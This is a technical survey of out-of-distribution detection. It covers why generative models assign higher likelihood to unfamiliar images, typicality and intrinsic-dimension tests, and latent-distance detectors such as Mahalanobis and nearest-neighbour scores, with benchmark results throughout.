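Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, which maps each image x through an invertible network f to a vector z of the same size and treats z as a sample from a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

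ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" compares the likelihoods that a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns to new CIFAR-10 images and to Street View House Numbers (SVHN), photographs of house numbers at the same size. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, a density ratio of roughly 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of the images the model was not trained on.

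After training on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, Glow also assigned higher density to MNIST digits than to the clothing images. The same reversal appeared in two other kinds of generative model. It occurred in only one direction, since Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues checked some simple explanations. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the reversal was present throughout training. The volume term seemed to be responsible, but the reversal persisted in flows where that term was the same for every image. Despite the reversal, the model never generated anything that looked like a house number.

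### Typicality tests on batches and single images

The missing house numbers suggested that the model's high-density region and its typical set were different places. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

score = |average of −ln p(x) over the batch − H|.

They estimated H by averaging −ln p(x) over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of size M from familiar images held out of training and took a value that 99% of those batches stayed below.

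With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the test could not detect CIFAR-10 images even with larger batches, because Glow assigned the two datasets nearly the same average likelihood.

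Other results in the same paper weaken the link with typical sets. A t-test comparing average log-likelihoods did just as well on the house numbers, flagging 44% of batches of two and all batches of ten. A test of whether z lies near the sphere of radius √d, the most literal use of the Gaussian shell, flagged only 9% of batches of two and 19% of batches of ten. The batch results therefore show that average likelihoods differ between the datasets, which could be true for reasons other than typical sets.

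Batches also assume that all the inputs in them come from the same source, whereas a user often has to decide about one input. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested single images and proposed a method called DoSE:

1. Compute several statistics for every training image. For Glow, these are ln p(x) and its two parts, ln p(z) and the volume term.
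2. Estimate how often each value of each statistic occurs, using a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at every observed value and adds the bumps up.
3. Score a new image by how rare its statistics are, whether they are unusually high or unusually low.

The table gives their AUROCs for Glow.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
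| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, shrunk | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |

Typicality detects the house-number images that plain likelihood misses, but does slightly worse than likelihood on the dataset pairs where likelihood already worked. DoSE does better when the model is trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, because the two parts of the log-likelihood differ between these datasets in opposite directions and nearly cancel when added.

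The row for upside-down photographs is the most worrying, because all three scores perform close to chance even though turning a photograph over could easily confuse a classifier. A likelihood score might therefore also miss the upside-down view that left Shah and colleagues' agent stuck.

### The coordinate-change objection

Density depends on the coordinates in which we describe the data. If z = f(x) for an invertible f, then

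p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so stretching a region lowers its density without changing its probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that even a perfect density model does not determine which inputs are anomalous. They hold that, with unlimited data, storing the same images in a different format should not change the answer.

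One of their examples replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. This spreads the data evenly over a cube where every point has density 1, so neither density nor typicality can distinguish any two inputs. They also prove that changing a single coordinate can give all points any chosen densities, as long as these vary continuously and stay above some positive number.

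This freedom remains even when the distribution is fixed in advance, like the Gaussian in a flow. Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier.

The same problem can arise with ordinary pixel values, without contrived maps. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of mostly black pixels with a few white ones. There are about a thousand times as many black pixels as white, but their shades span a thousand times the volume, so black and white have equal density. Density and typicality both pick out a rare dark grey instead of the white, though a viewer would hardly notice the grey.

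Even the Gaussian example depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe each point by its radius and angles, the density gains a factor of r^(d−1) and is highest near radius √d, where the samples are.

A ratio of two densities avoids the objection because the volume factor cancels. The ideal detection score that Paplhám and colleagues describe is such a ratio. But it requires a second distribution, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

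### Whether imperfect models are to blame

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models instead. They assume that an image of a house number has zero probability of appearing in CIFAR-10, however many images we collect. A perfect model would then give it zero density, which would remain zero under any change of coordinates.

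They also show that a small error can make foreign images more probable than real ones. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million images, and a model moves 1% of that probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image now has probability 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99×10⁻⁶ left for each real one. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images that the model generates are still real. With 100 foreign images, moving just 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more probable than a real image.

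Zhang and colleagues also object to the typical set itself. If 100 independent bits are each 1 with probability 75%, the most probable sequence is all ones, but it is not typical, because typical sequences have about 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify calling the all-ones sequence an anomaly.

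More generally, they prove that for any score computed from a single input, there is some alternative distribution against which it does no better than guessing. For example, if we move every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian onto one diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, the points form a different distribution, but each point's likelihood and typicality stay the same.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive, so the assumption of zero density is fragile. This is true but doesn't explain the observed failures. With noise of one brightness unit per colour value, an image 1,000 units away from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph would have a natural log-density more than 400,000 below that of an ordinary photograph, and a perfect model of pixel values would detect it easily. Glow instead assigned the house-number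 images log-densities about 2,300 higher than those of the photographs.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't be checked. If house numbers had a true probability of e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ under the CIFAR-10 distribution, nobody would ever see one in a sample, but they could still have the higher density if they occupied a small enough region.

A better test compares the likelihoods a model assigns to unfamiliar images and to its own samples, since it is by definition a perfect density model of its own samples. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. Poor fit can't explain this, so these models can assign high density to regions that contain little probability. But the model may still be wrong about the training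 data, if the digits should have had no density.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows give unfamiliar images high density because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that aren't specific to the training images. It also showed that a flow can learn low densities for particular unfamiliar images if training penalizes high ones. Zhang and colleagues did the same with another model while keeping the likelihood of familiar images high, so the reversal isn't an inevitable result of the data.

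Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), by contrast, take the success of their own typicality test in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* as evidence that the models need not be badly fitted. Zhang and colleagues answer that if a model wrongly gives some foreign images very high densities, a test for unusually high densities will catch them whatever the cause. A typicality test can therefore succeed whether or not the model is badly fitted.

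Better training does not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues compared flows of several sizes and found that detection did not improve steadily as the likelihood of familiar test data rose. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that, with a score computed layer by layer, partly trained flows performed at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. Zhang and colleagues' theory also allows for a model's error to help detection. When they treated one trained Glow as the true distribution, a second Glow with a worse fit separated the first Glow's samples from faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.96.

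### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain the reversal using local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which we can move from a point and stay within the region where the data or the model's probability is concentrated. A circle drawn in a plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1.

They illustrate the idea with a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The main Gaussian has standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny standard deviation ε in the third, so it is nearly a sheet. The other has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two, so it is nearly a line, and it has a small share δ of the probability. The density is higher at the centre of the line than at the centre of the sheet when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the density at the centre of the line is a thousand times higher, although only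 one sample in a million comes from the line.

This also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. Simple images vary in fewer ways and fill less volume, so a model can give them a high density while assigning them very little total probability. If it gave complex images a high density over their larger volume, their total probability would be large enough that the model would also generate them.

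Kamkari and colleagues use this for detection by estimating the dimension from the trained model. For a flow, they count the directions in which a small change in z noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image several times and record the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the region where the model concentrates its probability, so the dimension is d minus the number of independent directions. They count an input as familiar only if its likelihood and its dimension are both high.

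| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Flow: likelihood | Flow: with dimension | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Unlike typicality, the second condition does not worsen detection when likelihood already works. A competing method that corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses dropped from 0.987 to 0.771 on the last pair. However, the AUROCs with two thresholds are somewhat inflated, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires the unfamiliar images.

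The CelebA row conflicts with the earlier table, where Glow's likelihood reached 0.914 on the same two datasets. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version of the faces, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a routine choice in preparing images can determine whether likelihood works, much as Le Lan and Dinh would expect.

### Diffusion and language models since 2024

Diffusion models generate far better images than the early flows, but their likelihoods have the same bias. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) shows that they assign their highest densities to blurry or cartoon-like pictures. On a set of face photographs, the correlation between log-density and an image's information content, measured by compressed file size, had a magnitude of 97%. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable ImageNet pictures show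 single objects on plain backgrounds, and the least probable are densely textured.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an analysis of this bias by Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem. For inputs from any distribution Q,

average of ln p(x) = −(entropy of Q) − KL(Q, p),

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and measures how badly p fits Q. Simple images have low entropy, so they get a high average likelihood unless the misfit is large enough to cancel it.

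Likelihoods also vary more among photographs than among samples from the Gaussian. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, −ln p(x) averages 142 with a standard deviation of only 7. For ImageNet, *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) cites work by Guth and colleagues that found a broad, lopsided distribution. A simple but unfamiliar picture can therefore have a likelihood well within the normal range, which makes it harder to detect with a typicality test on single images.

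The choice of space seems to matter more than the choice between likelihood and typicality. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed diffusion-model likelihoods in the latent space of pretrained image networks instead of in pixel space, and plain likelihood performed on par with the best detection methods. The reversal, where outliers get higher likelihood than normal data, is rare in tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found that typicality did worse there than plain likelihood on every overall measure.

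Language models use perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p per token (a word or part of a word). *AP-OOD* (2026) tested it on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 over five kinds of unfamiliar text, compared with 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.65 for nearest-neighbour distance in latent space. Its AUROC ranged from 0.99 on Twitter posts to 0.48 on a collection of reports. The paper's proposed method, which learns how to combine the latent vectors of a text's tokens, averaged 0.87.

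### Errors of a downstream model

Nearly all of these results come from the detection test, with another dataset as the positive case. Likelihood clearly passes the variation test, since its values range widely even among familiar images. But these AUROCs don't measure whether a classifier or an agent would have behaved badly on the flagged inputs, and none of the experiments involved a learned goal.

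*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) comes closer to a prediction test. It studies probes, small classifiers that classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal activations. Using a model with public training data, the researchers checked that perplexity tracks how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. They then reworded true and false statements in various ways and found that the probes separated true from false less well under rewordings with higher average perplexity. This result relates averages over sets of statements, so it doesn't show how well perplexity would identify individual failures.

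In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to the features that a classifier extracts from its inputs. They found that the classifier's mistakes tended to occur where this model gave low probability, even on ordinary test images, so the probability was useful for more than detecting inputs from a different dataset.

*Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative models to locate the parts of abdominal scans that had caused another model to outline the liver wrongly. The method compared each scan with the generative model's reconstruction of it and did not use likelihoods.

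## Benchmarks that test whether latent distance detects unfamiliar inputs

Many detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in a classifier's latent space, instead of estimating a density for the pixels. In the standard benchmark, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and mix that dataset's test images with images from another, such as the SVHN house numbers. They then score every image with the detector and compute the AUROC for telling the two sources apart.

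Many papers also report a miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of the familiar test images pass. It is usually called FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, because familiar images count as the positives. Guessing gives a miss rate of 95%. Neither figure depends on whether the classifier's answers are right, so both measure only detection.

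### Mahalanobis distance to each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the detector that most later work builds on or competes with. It has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network. Compute the mean latent vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes.
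2. For a new image x, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from e(x) to every class mean and keep the smallest.
3. Change each pixel value by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction lowers that distance, and measure again. This tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.
4. Do the same in several layers and add up the results, with a weight for each layer.

The choice of distance comes from a link with ordinary classifiers. If the latent vectors of each class followed a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and all classes were equally common, the log-probability of class c would be

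μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹e(x) − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

plus a term that is the same for every class. This is linear in e(x), just like a network's output layer, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the latent vectors of an ordinary classifier might be Gaussian too. That doesn't follow, because other distributions also lead to linear formulas. When Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on the latent vectors of each class, every class failed it.

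The squared distance also contains the term e(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹e(x), which cancels out of the class probabilities. A latent vector can therefore be far from every class mean even when the classifier is nearly certain of its answer, so the distance can detect unfamiliar inputs that the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

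| Score | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With changed pixels | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the last two steps. But Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the dataset they wanted to detect, and users rarely have a sample of the inputs they want to detect. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, most AUROCs hardly changed, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.984 to 0.844.

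### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, which scales every latent vector to length 1, makes no assumption about the shape of each class. With N training vectors of m numbers each, measuring the distance r_k to the k-th nearest one amounts to estimating the density of the training data at the new input as

density ≈ k / (c · N · r_k^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that, given this estimate, a threshold on r_k makes the best possible decisions if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. Real unfamiliar inputs need not be spread like that, and they may also land where familiar ones are common.

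On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and four unfamiliar datasets, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.820 for the classifier's top probability and 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis AUROC was about 0.42 on two collections of scenes, so by that measure the scenes tended to look more familiar than ImageNet's test images. Searching only 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, worked as well as searching all of them.

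Sun and colleagues also used supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in latent space. The nearest-neighbour AUROC rose to 0.909, compared with 0.801 for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network.

### The length of latent vectors

When Sun and colleagues left out the scaling step, the miss rate was 61 percentage points higher. Familiar images tended to have longer latent vectors than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions.

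Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of latent vectors causes a related problem for Mahalanobis distance. If the latent vectors of a class followed a Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have almost the same length, just as samples from a standard Gaussian lie close to radius √d. In SwinV2-B, an image network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not.

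Black or single-coloured images can also pass as familiar, because they often produce weak activations and hence short vectors. The Mahalanobis detector for a SwinV2 network accepted more than 10% of the images for ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. When Müller and Hein scaled all latent vectors to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance, this no longer happened for any of the 17 kinds.

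They then compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier's top probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, scaled | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis, original | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled | 34.9% |

Scaling improved Mahalanobis distance in 41 of the 44 networks. In two of the three exceptions, the lengths already behaved roughly as expected under a Gaussian.

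Sun and colleagues reported the opposite order for the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. Part of the gap they found between the two scores probably came from scaling rather than from the use of neighbours. For a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, Müller and Hein found miss rates of 95.5% for the original Mahalanobis distance, 44.5% for the scaled version and 47.0% for the nearest-neighbour score. The scaled Mahalanobis miss rate also varied between networks, from 17.7% to 52.5% across the 44 networks.

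Some of the remaining misses are due to flaws in the benchmark, because most of its "unfamiliar" datasets contain images of ImageNet classes. On NINCO, a dataset with such images removed, scaling lowered the average miss rate by 10.9 points instead of 7.6. Even so, an average of 35% of unfamiliar images pass a threshold that already rejects 5% of familiar ones.

### Depth compared with Mahalanobis distance on text

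Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, built a detector around integrated rank-weighted depth, which averages the share of data on the less populated side of an input over many directions. It applies to text classifiers based on transformers, whose layers all produce vectors of the same size:

1. Average the text's latent vectors over all layers.
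2. Do the same for the training texts to which the network gives the label it has just given the new text.
3. Compute the depth of the new text's vector among those training vectors, and flag the text if the depth is below a threshold.

They tested it on classifiers of film reviews, newsgroup posts and questions, using texts from other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. The AUROCs below are averages over 1,440 combinations of network, dataset, random seed and training length.

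| Vectors used | Mahalanobis distance | Rank-weighted depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 0.904 | 0.961 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.812 | 0.970 |
| Output scores | 0.717 | 0.824 |

Depth was slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance on the last layer and did better only with other vectors. The best version of depth scored about three points higher than the best version of Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that vectors combined from several layers are too far from Gaussian for Mahalanobis distance, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. The lead also depends on the training data. Depth was well ahead on short film-review sentences, at 0.938 against 0.863, but Mahalanobis distance scored higher on a set of questions, at 0.990 against 0.976.

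A later comparison used half-space mass instead, and depth had the advantage on the last layer too. Colombo and colleagues created adversarial texts with nine methods that insert, delete or swap words or characters until a classifier changes its answer. With BERT, a widely used language model, the AUROC for detecting the altered texts was 0.920 for half-space mass and 0.888 for Mahalanobis distance. With RoBERTa, a related model, it was 0.934 for half-space mass and 0.899 for Mahalanobis distance. They counted only successful attacks as positive cases, so this is closer to the prediction test than detecting another dataset is.

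Both studies computed Mahalanobis scores without rescaling the vectors. Müller and Hein's results concern images, but depth's three-point lead is small enough that rescaling might remove it. There is also no sign that depth functions avoid a more basic limit that applies to every score computed from latent vectors.

### A classifier that can't tell dogs from cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified new images from these classes with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the latent vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

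Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, because almost any feature that separates animals from vehicles is enough to recognize a cat when the alternatives are airplanes and trucks.

Every latent distance, depth or density has the form s(e(x)), where s turns the latent vector e(x) into a score. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in something that e discards, then e(x) = e(x′), and their scores are equal whatever s is. A better distance formula can't distinguish them, and neither can more training data of the same kind, unless it changes e.

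Overlap between the latent vectors of familiar and unfamiliar inputs limits detection. Suppose 30% of unfamiliar inputs have latent vectors distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and a score perfectly separates the rest. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the miss rate is at least 0.95 × 30%, or 28.5%.

Inputs with the same latent vector get the same output from the network. This does no harm if the correct output is also the same, as with two cats in front of different sofas. But if the correct outputs differ, the network must be wrong about at least one input, and no latent score can show which. A CoinRun agent that doesn't represent the coin would have this problem when the coin moves.

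The classifier's confidence has the same limit, since the network computes it from the same latent vector. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Three classes are very few, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For each network and each unfamiliar dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate the latent vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. On the harder datasets, it still couldn't fully separate the two groups.

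Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the remaining error irreducible, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries. If a cluster of unfamiliar vectors sits in the middle of several familiar clusters, only a curved boundary could separate it. The likelihood ratio between unfamiliar and familiar inputs in latent space sets the true limit, but nobody can compute it exactly for these networks. The linear classifier is still a useful reference, since the practical detectors did worse.

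Much of the gap between the two came from irrelevant latent directions, which dilute a clear difference in the few relevant ones, as with a shift along one axis of a 100-dimensional Gaussian. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They pooled the latent vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images and computed the principal components, the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most.
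2. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components.
3. They computed Mahalanobis distance in each reduced space and picked the number of components with the highest AUROC.

This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed almost the whole gap to the linear classifier. But steps 1 and 3 both use the unfamiliar images, and the right choice differs between unfamiliar datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD (images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand) made detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs much worse.

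Some detectors are designed to find the relevant directions from familiar data alone. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class mean, so that directions common to all classes count for less. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-OOD with vision transformers and found that it detected unfamiliar inputs little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

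A more accurate description of the familiar data doesn't guarantee better detection either. With a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues replaced the estimated covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted the familiar data less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance when the familiar data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar inputs were shrunken ImageNet pictures. Whether it helps to measure distance in units of the data's own spread therefore depends on the unfamiliar inputs.

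### Using earlier layers and preserving distances

Earlier layers of a network hold information that later layers discard, and the simplest way to recover it is to measure distance in those earlier layers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance often detected unfamiliar images better in earlier layers than in the last one, and the text detector's best results came from averaging all layers. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) also uses every layer. It tests statistically whether an input's nearest neighbours in one class are closer than those in the other classes, and combines the results across layers. The method gives no answer if the evidence for every class is too weak or if the input is too far from the convex hull of the predicted class.

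Colombo and colleagues saved their text classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps and showed no overfitting afterwards, but detection generally got worse as training continued. This may be because the networks kept discarding features they didn't need, although the experiment didn't measure what the latent vectors contained.

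Another approach is to build layers that can't bring different inputs too close together. Many networks use residual layers, which compute x + g(x). If g changes by at most a fraction a < 1 of any change in its input, then

(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖,

so two different inputs always stay different. Spectral normalization, a limit on how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector, is one way to keep a small. Müller and Hein cite work from 2023 by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues that used it to fit Gaussian mixtures to latent vectors on small datasets. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to add such mixtures to existing ImageNet networks without retraining had not succeeded.

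The guarantee is also weak. After ten layers with a = 0.5, it ensures only that at least about a thousandth of the original distance remains. Any continuous network that reduces 3,072 colour values to 512 latent numbers must give some different inputs the same vector. The layers also preserve only distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of what matters in a picture.

### Broader training

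Training on more varied data can lead a network to keep more features. Müller and Hein report results for ten networks in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes and one first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The broader training lowered the scaled Mahalanobis miss rate in all ten networks, by 4 to 20 percentage points. The average reduction was 15 points, about twice the gain from scaling.

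But pretraining may make some of the test images familiar. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k may already have learned from them. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with similar accuracy. This comparison used the classifier's top probability, but the same doubt about whether the images are unfamiliar applies to tests of latent distance.

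A self-supervised network learns from images without labels, so it isn't limited to features that separate a chosen set of classes. The largest network in Li and colleagues' study, a version of DINOv2, was trained this way on a very large collection of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear classifier given this network's latent vectors still had an AUROC below 0.95. A score of 0.95 is what we would see if a tenth of the unfamiliar images overlapped completely with familiar ones and the rest were perfectly separable. The best practical detector scored lower still, mostly because of irrelevant directions. Across networks, the linear classifier's error shrank only slowly as models and data grew.

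Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps it detect later ones mainly when they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

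A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on images that had been altered without changing their labels, such as blurred photographs. That is a large loss in accuracy to accept in exchange for detecting these images if the model is also meant to classify them.

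### The case for using these detectors anyway

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on familiar data to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally the wrong approach. Researchers who develop detectors usually don't claim to detect every unfamiliar input. Colombo and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect good results on every type of unfamiliar data, and Sun and colleagues describe their varied test datasets as an approximation of the full range. Müller and Hein argue on practical grounds that a method that works on a finished network may be the only option, because the best available networks are often trained on huge or private datasets and users can't repeat that training.

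Accepting many false alarms can also be reasonable. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that calling a malignant tumour benign is far worse than the reverse, and they design their method to give no answer by default. A detector that catches two thirds of unfamiliar inputs can be worth having if a false alarm only means that a doctor takes a second look.

These are good reasons to use a detector as one safeguard among several, but they don't answer the objection about discarded features. A stricter threshold catches more inputs whose latent vectors are somewhat unusual, but it rejects dogs with cat-like latent vectors only about as often as it rejects real cats.

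## Studies of whether latent distance predicts mistakes

A latent distance can miss inputs that the model gets wrong, such as the dogs that a classifier took for cats, and can flag inputs that the model gets right. To measure how often each happens, a study has to count the model's mistakes as the positive cases and include inputs from outside the standard test set, where Bonnasse-Gahot's link between distance and error might not hold.

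### Distance compared with the classifier's own confidence

The probability a classifier assigns to its top answer is the obvious alternative to a distance, because it requires no extra computation. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with Mahalanobis distance and several other scores on six image datasets. They tested familiar images and three kinds of shift: damage such as noise or blur, new subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes.

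Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. They rank the inputs by score, accept the best-ranked one, then the best two, and so on, and average the error rates of these sets. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the score ranks that image last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the score ranks it first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

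The table gives these averages as percentages for a vision transformer, and lower is better. In the tests with new classes, every answer to an unfamiliar image counts as an error.

| Training images | Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | New subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue slides | New subtypes | 6.3% | 9.5% |
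| CIFAR-100 | New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers | New classes, held-out digits | 14.7% | 12.4% |

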